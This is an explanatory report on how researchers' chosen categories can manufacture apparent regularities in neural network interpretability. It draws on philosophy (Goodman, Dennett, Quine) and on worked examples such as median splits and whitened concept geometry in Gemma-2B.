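# Chosen categories and real structure in reported neural network regularities

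## What counts as a regularity and where the researcher's choices enter

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, but nobody can tell how the finished network works by looking at its weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out, by studying what happens inside the network between input and output.

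Much of what the field publishes consists of general statements about a network's parts or representations, such as that circuits for rare words are larger than circuits for common ones, that representations of the months of the year lie on a circle, or that the same detectors appear in networks that different groups trained. This report calls such statements regularities. Every regularity depends on groupings that somebody chose, and sometimes that choice is enough to produce the pattern.

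### The parts of a network

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with each input while the model's weights stay fixed.

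The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each token position the network holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. One half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions: a head computes how much weight each position should give to the others, and adds the resulting mixture to the stream. The other half, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Its units are neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

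h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention heads have made their addition. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus the sum of all earlier contributions (leaving aside some rescaling between layers). This is why researchers can study one head or one MLP and speak of its share in the result.

The activations at one place in the network define a point in space, with one coordinate per activation. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the coordinates, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one coordinate. Researchers measure how strongly an activation vector h points along a direction φ by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

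### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors, which are units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at a different orientation. Barez and colleagues also require the activation to causally influence what the network does with the property.

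Features and neurons do not match up one to one. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons so that the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's output, with the rest of the network disabled, matches the whole network's output.

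To find the components that belong in a circuit, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from another input and measures the change in output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) illustrates this with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If inserting a value from the Italian prompt into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that value carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so the choice of the second prompt limits what a researcher can find.

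Two more tools work directly on activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from them, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions while learning to express activations as sums of a few of them. It needs no labels in advance. Researchers name the directions afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs on which each one is most active.

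### Universality as a research aim

Researchers can use these tools to describe a single network without looking for general patterns. Olah and colleagues argued for going further in the 2020 article, where they made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. The first two are that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. The third, known as universality, is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

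Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, came from vision. Four networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) all contained curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth surface on the other. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new network in it. If it is mostly false, they have to pick a handful of important models, study each from scratch and hope that the models stop changing every year.

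The article also contains an early version of a worry that recurs throughout this subject, which is that a high correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in another does not establish that the same feature formed in both. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies are different features, but their activations will correlate strongly because they respond to many of the same photographs.

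Later work has both supported and qualified the proposal. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that small networks consistently learn one family of algorithms for a mathematical task, but that the particular circuits vary arbitrarily from network to network. Barez and colleagues judge that there is good evidence for recurring algorithms and less for convergence of representations.

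### Four choices behind any regularity

A regularity generalises over categories. A category is any grouping of inputs, concepts or network parts that the researcher or a method imposes before stating the regularity. Choices enter at four points, and every measurement of a network requires all four.

The researcher has to decide what counts as one unit. The architecture already divides a network into neurons, heads and layers, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads are polysemantic, just as neurons are, and that some representations may extend over several layers. How the researcher describes the parts can also reverse a conclusion about whether networks have learned the same structure. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular addition problem (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) had learned disjoint circuits, an apparent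 counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines these circuits using topology and reports that they share one geometry.

To train a probe for a concept, someone must first label each input by whether the concept applies, so a probe can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for. Naming a network's parts after finding them avoids this problem, but Sharkey and colleagues note that a researcher who reads the inputs that score highest on an arbitrary direction in activation space will often find a plausible description for it anyway. A network's own concepts also may not have names in any human language.

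The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of labels. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated given directions in BERT, a language model from Google. Annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the sentences came from, even though the model was unchanged.

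Finally, researchers have to choose a statistic to summarize thousands of measurements. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that started training from different random weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens of text. From each of these correlations they subtracted the best correlation available after a random rotation of the other copy's neurons. They then averaged the differences and called the neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. They acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, so their main result, that 1 to 5% of neurons in the models they tested are universal, depends partly on the choice of 0.5 as well as on GPT-2 itself.

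An average can hide as much as a threshold can. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit's performance varies so widely within a task that it may approximate the network well on average but poorly on any particular input.

### The confound

A reported regularity is confounded if the pattern would appear at about the same strength even if the network lacked the claimed structure. The researcher's choices only become a problem when they alone produce the pattern.

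This definition refers to the structure *claimed*, so a pattern that is worthless as evidence for an ambitious claim can still be good evidence for a modest one. It includes *at about the same strength* because a pattern can be far stronger than chance and still no stronger than the choices alone would make it. Because the definition concerns what *would* happen, checking it requires a comparison case without the structure, and an untrained network is one candidate.

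Probability gives a compact version. What matters is the ratio

P(pattern | structure present) / P(pattern | structure absent)

and a confound pushes this ratio towards 1. Seeing the pattern should then leave one's confidence in the structure roughly where it was before. It should not lower it either: a confounded regularity may still be true, only this evidence does not support it.

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It distinguishes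 errors of estimation, such as the salmon study's missing correction, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. More data would not fix the second kind of error, which a researcher makes by reporting that a probe can read a concept from the activations and concluding that the network computes it.

### Grammar heads and meaning heads: an invented example

The following study and its results are invented. A researcher examines GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. She writes one set of sentences that test grammar ("The keys to the cabinet *are* …") and another that test meaning ("The surgeon works in a *hospital*"). For each head, she computes the average size of its output on each set. She labels the head "grammar" if its average is larger on the grammar set and "meaning" otherwise. Each label applies to 72 of the 144 heads. The average layer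 is 5.5 for grammar heads and 7.5 for meaning heads, so she reports that grammar heads come earlier in GPT-2 small.

Her arithmetic is correct. But the network may contain no grammar heads and no meaning heads, and she could have obtained the same result in any of these ways:

- The labelling rule has no third option. A head that always attends to the previous token, whatever the text, still ends up on one side or the other. Two kinds of head were certain to come out of this procedure, whatever went in.
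- The test sets differ in more than grammar and meaning. Suppose the grammar sentences are shorter, and early heads happen to produce larger outputs on short sentences while late heads do so on long ones. The network then does have an ordering by depth, but it is an ordering by sentence length. Word frequency or punctuation could do the same.
- The grammar items may depend on neighbouring words and the meaning items on distant ones. In that case "near" and "far" would be better names for the two groups, and grammar items with a long clause between subject and verb might reverse the order.
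- "Excites" could have meant something else: how sharply the head concentrates its attention, say, or how far the answer moves under patching. If she tried several measures and several pairs of test sets and kept the clearest result, then her selection helped to make the pattern.
- A few heads may account for the whole gap. Start with six heads of each label in every layer, so that both groups average 6.5. Now relabel the six meaning heads of layer 1 as grammar and the six grammar heads of layer 12 as meaning. The gap is already 1.8 layers, although ten of the twelve layers show no tendency whatever.

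Another, less obvious way concerns how much evidence 144 heads provide. Heads in the same layer all take their input from the same residual stream and may well lean the same way on any two piles of sentences, so they may not be independent observations. If she had assigned the labels to individual heads at random, 72 to each side, the gap between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.58 layers, and a gap of two layers would be more than three standard deviations out. In the extreme case, where all twelve heads in a layer share a label and six layers fall on each side at random, the standard deviation rises to about 2.1 layers. She would then have only twelve observations, and a gap of two layers would be about what arbitrary labels produce.

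## When a category belongs to the network

The researcher in the invented study of grammar heads and meaning heads chose her labels, as does everyone who reports a regularity. Some chosen labels still pick out real divisions. Philosophers were asking what separates these labels from arbitrary ones long before transformers existed. Their answers sometimes conflict, but they apply fairly well to neural networks.

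### Grue, ravens and natural kinds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds people have examined so far are green and, since t is in the future, they are all grue too. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations disagree about every emerald first observed after t.

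Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if observed before t, green otherwise) would have to define "green" using a date, as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise.

Goodman called a predicate projectible if it can support a generalisation from old cases to new ones. Quine (1969) defines two predicates as projectible when things that have both are evidence that everything with the first also has the second. Goodman's account of which predicates qualify relied on entrenchment, his term for roughly how often people have already used a predicate to generalise.

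"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, seems to support a claim about ravens. Quine's answer is that the negation of a projectible predicate, such as "non-black", need not be projectible. The invented study runs into this problem because its author applied the label "meaning" to every head that did not qualify as "grammar". Even if "grammar" were a good category, the remaining heads could have so little in common that observing some of them would give no evidence about the next one.

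The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts kinds that exist in nature with conventional kinds, whose boundaries people fix. Quine thought that people begin with an inborn sense of similarity, which natural selection has fitted to the regularities of their surroundings, and that science gradually replaces it with standards drawn from theory. This gives some reason to trust "green" as a category for emeralds, but much less reason to trust "grammar" as a category for activations, which our ancestors never had to sort. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars looks as artificial to people as grue does. Annotators also gave the same BERT direction different meanings on different datasets, so the label they chose for one dataset did not project to the next.

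### Patterns as compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a criterion that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. For him, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is six frames of 900 dots each. One program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, then adding random noise, much more in some frames than in others. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, giving the rule and the dots that break it takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that the saving disappears, and Dennett concludes that the bars are not there, even though the same program made the frame.

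Dennett argues that sending a name for each frame instead of the frame itself doesn't shorten the message, because a code has to work for every possible frame, and naming them all would take names as long as the frames themselves. Likewise, when a researcher or an algorithm can add categories at will, the length of a description has to include the information needed to specify those categories.

Dennett also accepts that one body of data can contain several real patterns. He imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and so uses a more complicated rule with an error rate of 5%. Both make money, and Dennett sees no ground for saying that one of them must be wrong, since they trade simplicity against accuracy differently. In McAllister's summary, Dennett separates real patterns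 from spurious ones by economy of description and by projectability, which is also Goodman's condition.

### Four criteria that can come apart

From these texts, and from one thing that emeralds do not do, namely compute, it is possible to derive four criteria for a category in a network:

- The category has *gaps* if the cases fall into groups with few or none in between. This is the old idea of carving nature at its joints.
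- The category *projects* if knowing which group a new case belongs to helps to predict something further about it.
- The network *uses* the distinction if changing it inside the network changes what the network does.
- The finding is *robust* if it survives when the researcher substitutes other categories that would have been just as reasonable at the outset.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which is the only one of the three conditions that a probe alone tests. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent. If a researcher takes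 an input without the property and patches in the activations that go with the property, the network should become more likely to treat the input as having it.

A category can meet some of the four criteria and fail others. For example, a model that answers arithmetic questions in English and Russian might have early activations that form two well-separated clusters, one per language, and a new Russian question would fall in the Russian cluster. The language category would then have a gap between its groups and project to new cases. But if swapping the language information between English and Russian questions leaves every answer unchanged, the network does not use the distinction for arithmetic.

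*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a real case of projection without use. A probe was trained to predict whether film-review sentences were positive or negative from the activations of a BERT model with random weights, and it achieved nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences. The sentences themselves differ, and even a random network preserves some of those differences in its activations, but an untrained network does not use sentiment to perform a task.

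However, a network may fail a test of use even when it does use the category. If several pathways can each produce the same behaviour, removing the information from one may have no effect on the behaviour because another compensates.

If a pattern disappears under a rival category, that counts against its robustness only if the rival preserves the information that the claim is about. Dennett points out that if someone rewrites a noisy frame in hexadecimal, which groups the dots in fours, the bars become almost impossible to see, because groups of four don't line up with groups of ten. The bars are still in the data, so this failure reflects only the choice of hexadecimal. The dispute over modular addition is a better example of a finding that was not robust, because both descriptions were serious candidates, and whether researchers concluded that the networks had learned disjoint circuits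 or a shared geometry depended on which description they used.

### Cutting a continuum in two

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that seems to track how formal a sentence is, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The scores are spread evenly across that range. She calls sentences above 0.5 formal and the rest informal. The mean score is then 0.25 for the informal group and 0.75 for the formal group.

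She then asks how much of the variance her two groups explain. Each group mean lies 1/4 from the overall mean of 1/2, so the variance between the groups is (1/4)² = 1/16. The variance of scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 1/12. The share explained is

(1/16) / (1/12) = 12/16 = 75%

If a researcher splits sentences whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, the two groups account for 75% of the variance, even though the sentences don't fall into two kinds. A significance test would not reveal the problem, because she used the scores to form the groups and then tested whether the groups differ in their scores. With only ten sentences in each group, the difference of 0.5 between the means is nearly eight standard errors. The same problem arises with a bell curve, where a split in the middle explains about 64% of the variance. Adding groups raises the share further. For evenly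 spread scores, k equal slices explain 1 − 1/k² of the variance, so three groups would explain 89% and ten would explain 99%.

Suppose instead that half the scores lay between 0.15 and 0.35 and the other half between 0.65 and 0.85. The group means would again be 0.25 and 0.75, so reporting only the means would not distinguish this case from the first. The groups would now explain about 95% of the variance. The baseline for that figure is the 75% from the first case, and comparing it with zero greatly overstates the evidence for kinds.

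Moving the cut, an obvious robustness check, also fails to catch the mistake. If she moves it to any other point c, the group means become c/2 and (1 + c)/2, which still differ by 0.5. To learn anything, she would need a rival model that treats formality as a continuous quantity, or a statistical test for gaps.

Dennett's criterion does classify both cases correctly. To send one of the evenly spread scores, she could first send its group, which takes one bit. Knowing the group halves the range where the score can lie and saves exactly one bit, so the grouping gains nothing. In the version with a gap, the same one-bit label narrows the range to a fifth and saves about 2.3 bits.

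The network might still treat formality as two categories, even though the scores show no gap. A later layer might produce one kind of reply for scores below 0.5 and another for scores above it. Moving a score from 0.45 to 0.55 would then change the kind of reply, while moving it from 0.65 to 0.75 would not. Because the network itself would divide the scores at 0.5, the category would belong to it, and the researcher would have a reason to choose that cutoff over 0.3.

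Finding a threshold in the network near 0.5 would not be enough, however. Many networks are built from neurons that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, and each of these neurons cuts the space of activations in two. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, who asked how to "carve a neural network at the joints", describe how the neurons together divide this space into regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the network applies a single linear transformation plus a constant. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there are boundaries throughout the space. Crossing one switches a single neuron on or off. Neighbouring polytopes usually transform their inputs in similar ways, so a boundary's importance depends on how much the output changes there.

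Black and colleagues proposed groups of nearby polytopes as an alternative to directions as the basic unit of description. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found, as they had predicted, that most clusters had a single recognisable meaning. But the directions they extracted with a standard decomposition method also mostly had single meanings. Both ways of dividing up the network worked, as Jones's and Brown's patterns both did.

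### "The categories were chosen"

A sceptic may want to skip all these tests and argue directly from the fact of choice:

1. Somebody chose the categories in which the regularity is stated.
2. Therefore the regularity is about the chooser and not about the network.

This argument is invalid as it stands, because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. Dennett supplies a good counterexample, although he uses it for another purpose. He defines the centre of population of the United States as the point with equal numbers of inhabitants to the north and south, and to the east and west. He has to make some arbitrary decisions, such as leaving out astronauts in orbit and locating each person by their navel. He doubts that the result is of any use to science, but he is sure that the centre lies west of where it was ten years earlier. If it does, that is because of where Americans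 live, even though Dennett chose the definition.

The argument is missing the premise that the pattern *depends* on the choice of categories, which can mean two things. It may mean only that other categories would have led to other findings. That is true of nearly every measurement, including the centre of population, and is too weak to support the conclusion. Or it may mean that the pattern is confounded in the sense defined earlier, because these categories would have produced it whether or not the network had the claimed structure. In the second sense, the premise lets the argument show that the pattern is no evidence for that structure, but not that the regularity is about the chooser.

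Whether the second premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between two claims in the same paper. In the formality example, any network with evenly spread scores would give two groups whose means are 0.5 apart, so this difference is no evidence of two kinds. But the even spread does not depend on where she put the cut, and it could well be a fact about the network and the sentences she fed it.

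In an intermediate case, the result reverses under another, equally reasonable category. If grammar heads come before meaning heads when the grammar sentences are short, but after them when those sentences have long clauses in the middle, then "grammar heads come earlier" is false as a general statement. "Heads that respond more to these short sentences come earlier" may still be true, but it is a much less interesting claim.

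Finding categories with an algorithm, without human labels, doesn't show that they belong to the network either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already committed to the theory that features are linear and that only a few are active at once.

### Realists and pragmatists

The criteria leave open whether a network has one correct description for categories to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does, at least in an idealised form. On their "explanatory view", a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than the faithfulness used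 for circuits, which concerns only the final output. For example, if two programs sort every list correctly by different methods, a description of one would match the other's output but be wrong about every step.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the view with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. They argue that networks make accurate predictions about cases outside their training data, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the data. This is a reasonable argument that some structure exists, but it does not show that the structure matches grammar, meaning or any other category a researcher brings to it. They also accept that a network may have memorised some of its answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

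Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction gives realists a more exact account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds a and b, stores the sum, and then adds c. A researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the activations where it supposedly stores the first sum with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the proposal is right, the network should answer 12, which is 9 + 3. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm would give.

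This is a far more direct test than a probe of whether the network uses a category, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises two problems. A high score for one algorithm does not rule out a high score for an incompatible one. And if researchers are allowed to match variables to activations flexibly enough, the score can be high even though the network does not implement the algorithm. In a general discussion of Dennett's theory, Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* makes a proposal that fits the second problem well: the interpretation should be simple enough that a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. An elaborate translation may itself perform the computation credited to the network.

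The position in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is pragmatist. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation independently of anyone's purpose, and holds that there is an objectively best one once the purpose is fixed. Fixing it means declaring three things: which questions about the network the explanation must answer (and how much weight each has), what forms of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error,

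L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if only one permitted explanation achieves the minimum, apart from differences that were declared irrelevant in advance.

A researcher could choose the three ingredients so that her favourite explanation wins. The paper concedes this and says she should report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. The researcher in the invented study allowed only explanations with exactly two types of head, so a reader who knew this would not count her finding two as evidence for that number. Asking fewer questions cannot make the explanation unique either. If some explanation answers all the questions perfectly, dropping questions can add other explanations that do so but cannot rule any out.

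The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The pragmatist paper does not ask anyone to give up realism, but it points out that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which is the identifiability problem again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and goals, since someone who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. The two camps still disagree about whether matching the network's own steps has a special status among the things a researcher could ask for. Settling that would not change what a researcher has to do to show that the network uses a given distinction.

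### Whether everything in a network has a name

A realist could be right that a network runs a definite algorithm but wrong to expect it to consist of parts that people can name. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against that expectation in a 2024 essay. He accepted that networks represent some features as directions, but he doubted that they represent everything this way or that each direction has a single meaning people can grasp in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

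Part of Smith's case is about concepts. It is hard to say whether "greyhound" is a simple concept, as "dog" seems to be, or a variation on "dog". If the world has no unique division into simple concepts, it is unclear what a complete catalogue would list. Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and collecting the inputs on which the counter is high would not explain it to someone who didn't understand the loop. Smith had run into something similar in small language models. Some features tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in the circuit he was examining, but the inputs that most strongly activated them suggested a narrower meaning.

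Smith's more radical argument comes from Dennett's work on mental representation. Stored rules alone can't explain how a chess player moves a knight, because something has to apply each rule, and if that requires another stored rule, the explanation never ends. At some point the player must simply be disposed to move knights correctly, without a rule written anywhere. Smith calls such knowledge tacit. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a long search through possible continuations gave the first a higher expected value. The program records its decision, but there may be no single place where the reasons are represented.

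The criterion of use is limited in what it can establish, because a network as a whole may behave according to a distinction even if a researcher tests every direction she can think of and finds none that carries it.

Readers of the essay asked Smith whether any experiment could distinguish "the network has no such features" from "it has them, but people cannot understand them", and he agreed that this is difficult. He suggested that the strong hypothesis would be weakened by a structure that clearly has a function in the network but does not fit the model of one direction per feature, and he cited features that need more than one dimension. Defenders can respond by broadening the definition of "feature", but this makes the hypothesis harder to refute. One objection to the AlphaZero example is that its search is ordinary program code wrapped around a network. Smith said he would be surprised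 to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and he offered the example only to prove that a system can have knowledge it does not represent explicitly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true, but the field's dependence on the conjecture is not evidence for it.

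Smith's objection does little to weaken the claim that one particular category is real, because a researcher can test that category without describing the rest of the network. It is a serious problem for a plan to list all of a network's features and check whether each is safe, because the list would omit any behaviour that no feature represents.

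## Geometric patterns that arbitrary word lists also show

Testing one category is easier than cataloguing every feature, and researchers often do it by looking for geometric shapes. They represent each concept as a point or vector and report that related concepts form a triangle, a right angle or a circle. Some of these shapes would appear for almost any list of words because of the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Others come from how often words appear together in text, and a network can contain them without using them.

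### Simplices and right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claimed that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex. A simplex with k corners has k − 1 dimensions, so three points form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. They also claimed that concepts in a hierarchy are orthogonal, or perpendicular, in the sense that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal" and to the step from "mammal" to "bird".

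The reasoning starts from the model's output. For a text x, the last layer produces a vector λ(x). The model also has a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If someone adds a vector v to λ(x), the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ change by

v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

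A good vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "sparrow". Every animal word's vector must then have the same dot product with that vector, so the difference between a mammal word's vector and a bird word's vector must be perpendicular to it.

To test this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, Park and colleagues proceeded in five steps:

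1. They took the unembedding of every token.
2. They whitened these vectors with the formula g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ). This subtracts the average vector and then stretches or squeezes the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction.
3. They took word lists from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by which is a kind of which. The list for "animal" includes every word below "animal" in the hierarchy. They kept concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, 957 in all.
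4. For each concept they estimated a vector by a form of linear discriminant analysis. It starts from the average of the listed words and gives less weight to directions in which those words differ from one another.
5. They computed cosines between the resulting vectors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

The second step, whitening, is a substantial choice because the model's behaviour does not determine which vectors are perpendicular. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the unembeddings and the matching inverse to λ(x) leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues chose whitening because, in their theory, it makes concepts that can vary freely, such as the sex of a subject and the language of a text, perpendicular. In their 2025 ICLR version, they report that the right angles between levels of the hierarchy disappear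 if they subtract the average but skip the whitening.

The researchers also chose the word lists. WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", so for their pictures of mammals, birds and fish they used lists they generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand.

### The same shapes from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to categories that should not have this structure. Random concepts, each defined by a list of unrelated things, gave the same polytopes and right angles, as did semantic opposites such as joy and sadness. Replacing the trained word vectors with random ones also gave similar pictures.

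The result for opposites is less damaging to Park and colleagues' theory than it looks. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so under the theory their vectors share an "emotion" component, just as "mammal" and "bird" share an "animal" component. The theory doesn't require the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. The nonsense lists are a much more serious problem because no theory of meaning predicts a structure for them.

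Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Similarly, any set of up to n + 1 points in n dimensions forms a simplex unless one point is an exact weighted combination of the others, with weights that sum to 1. In Gemma's space, this applies to sets of up to 2,049 concepts. Finding that the vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a simplex therefore shows only that none of them is such a combination of the others.

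The right angles take a little more work, and the argument has two cases. In the first, the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words. Put the word vectors in the rows of a matrix X, with k words and n dimensions, and leave the subtraction of the average aside for a moment. Up to a constant, the dot products between all pairs of whitened words are the entries of

P = X (XᵀX)⁺ Xᵀ

where ⁺ is a generalised inverse. This matrix is a projection onto the space that the columns of X span. If the k word vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≥ k, then P is the identity matrix. Every word is then exactly perpendicular to every other, whatever the model learned. (Subtracting the average first leaves every pair with the same small cosine, −1/(k − 1), which does not affect the next step.)

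Now invent any hierarchy. Let the parent be a list of M words and the child any m of them, and use the plain average of each list as its vector, p for the parent and c for the child. For perpendicular words of length 1, both p · c and p · p equal 1/M. Hence

p · (c − p) = 1/M − 1/M = 0

Under the theorem, the parent category's vector is exactly perpendicular to the vector from parent to child. This holds for animals and mammals, and it holds equally well if the parent category is "spoon", "Tuesday" and "gravel" and the child is "spoon" alone.

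Gemma falls under the second case, because 256,000 vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 2,048 dimensions, though they can be nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random directions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's n coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is 1/√n. For n = 2,048 this is about 0.022, so the invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem up to errors of about that size.

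Words are not random directions, but whitening forces them to resemble random directions on average. Because P is a projection, its squared entries sum to n. If the whitened words are about equally long, their root-mean-square cosine has to be

√( (k − n) / (n(k − 1)) )

which for Gemma is also 0.022. No training could have produced a different figure.

Whitened vectors can still carry meaning. The constraint applies to an average over some 33 billion pairs of words, so the words in a real category can still have much larger cosines with one another. Researchers can test whether they do, but not with the kind of picture that both groups drew. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, each word on a list of M words has a dot product of 1/M with the list's average, which is also the average's squared length. Dividing the dot products by that squared length gives every listed word a score of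 1 and every other word a score close to 0, even if the list is arbitrary. The picture can distinguish animals from an arbitrary list only if it includes animal words that were not used to estimate the "animal" vector.

### What the published version can show

The first version of the paper included one such test. It estimated each vector from 80% of the words and found that the remaining 20% scored close to 1, but it had no comparison case. In the published version, Park and colleagues changed the split to 70% and 30% and repeated the analysis after shuffling the unembeddings, so that each word received another word's vector while the lists stayed the same.

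| Test | Gemma's own vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of held-out words on their own concept | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosines between sibling concepts | follow the WordNet hierarchy | near 0 |
| Parent against the step to the child, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, with each list cut to its own random 70% | near 0 | around −0.2 |

The first two rows are good evidence. A vector estimated from some animal words picks out other animal words, and "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors. Both effects depend on which vector belongs to which word. They hold for most of the noun concepts, and the results are similar for the verbs and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

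The third row confirms the critics' point. With complete lists, the right angle between parent and child also appears in shuffled data. Park and colleagues explain in an appendix that this happens because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, and their calculation is essentially the one above.

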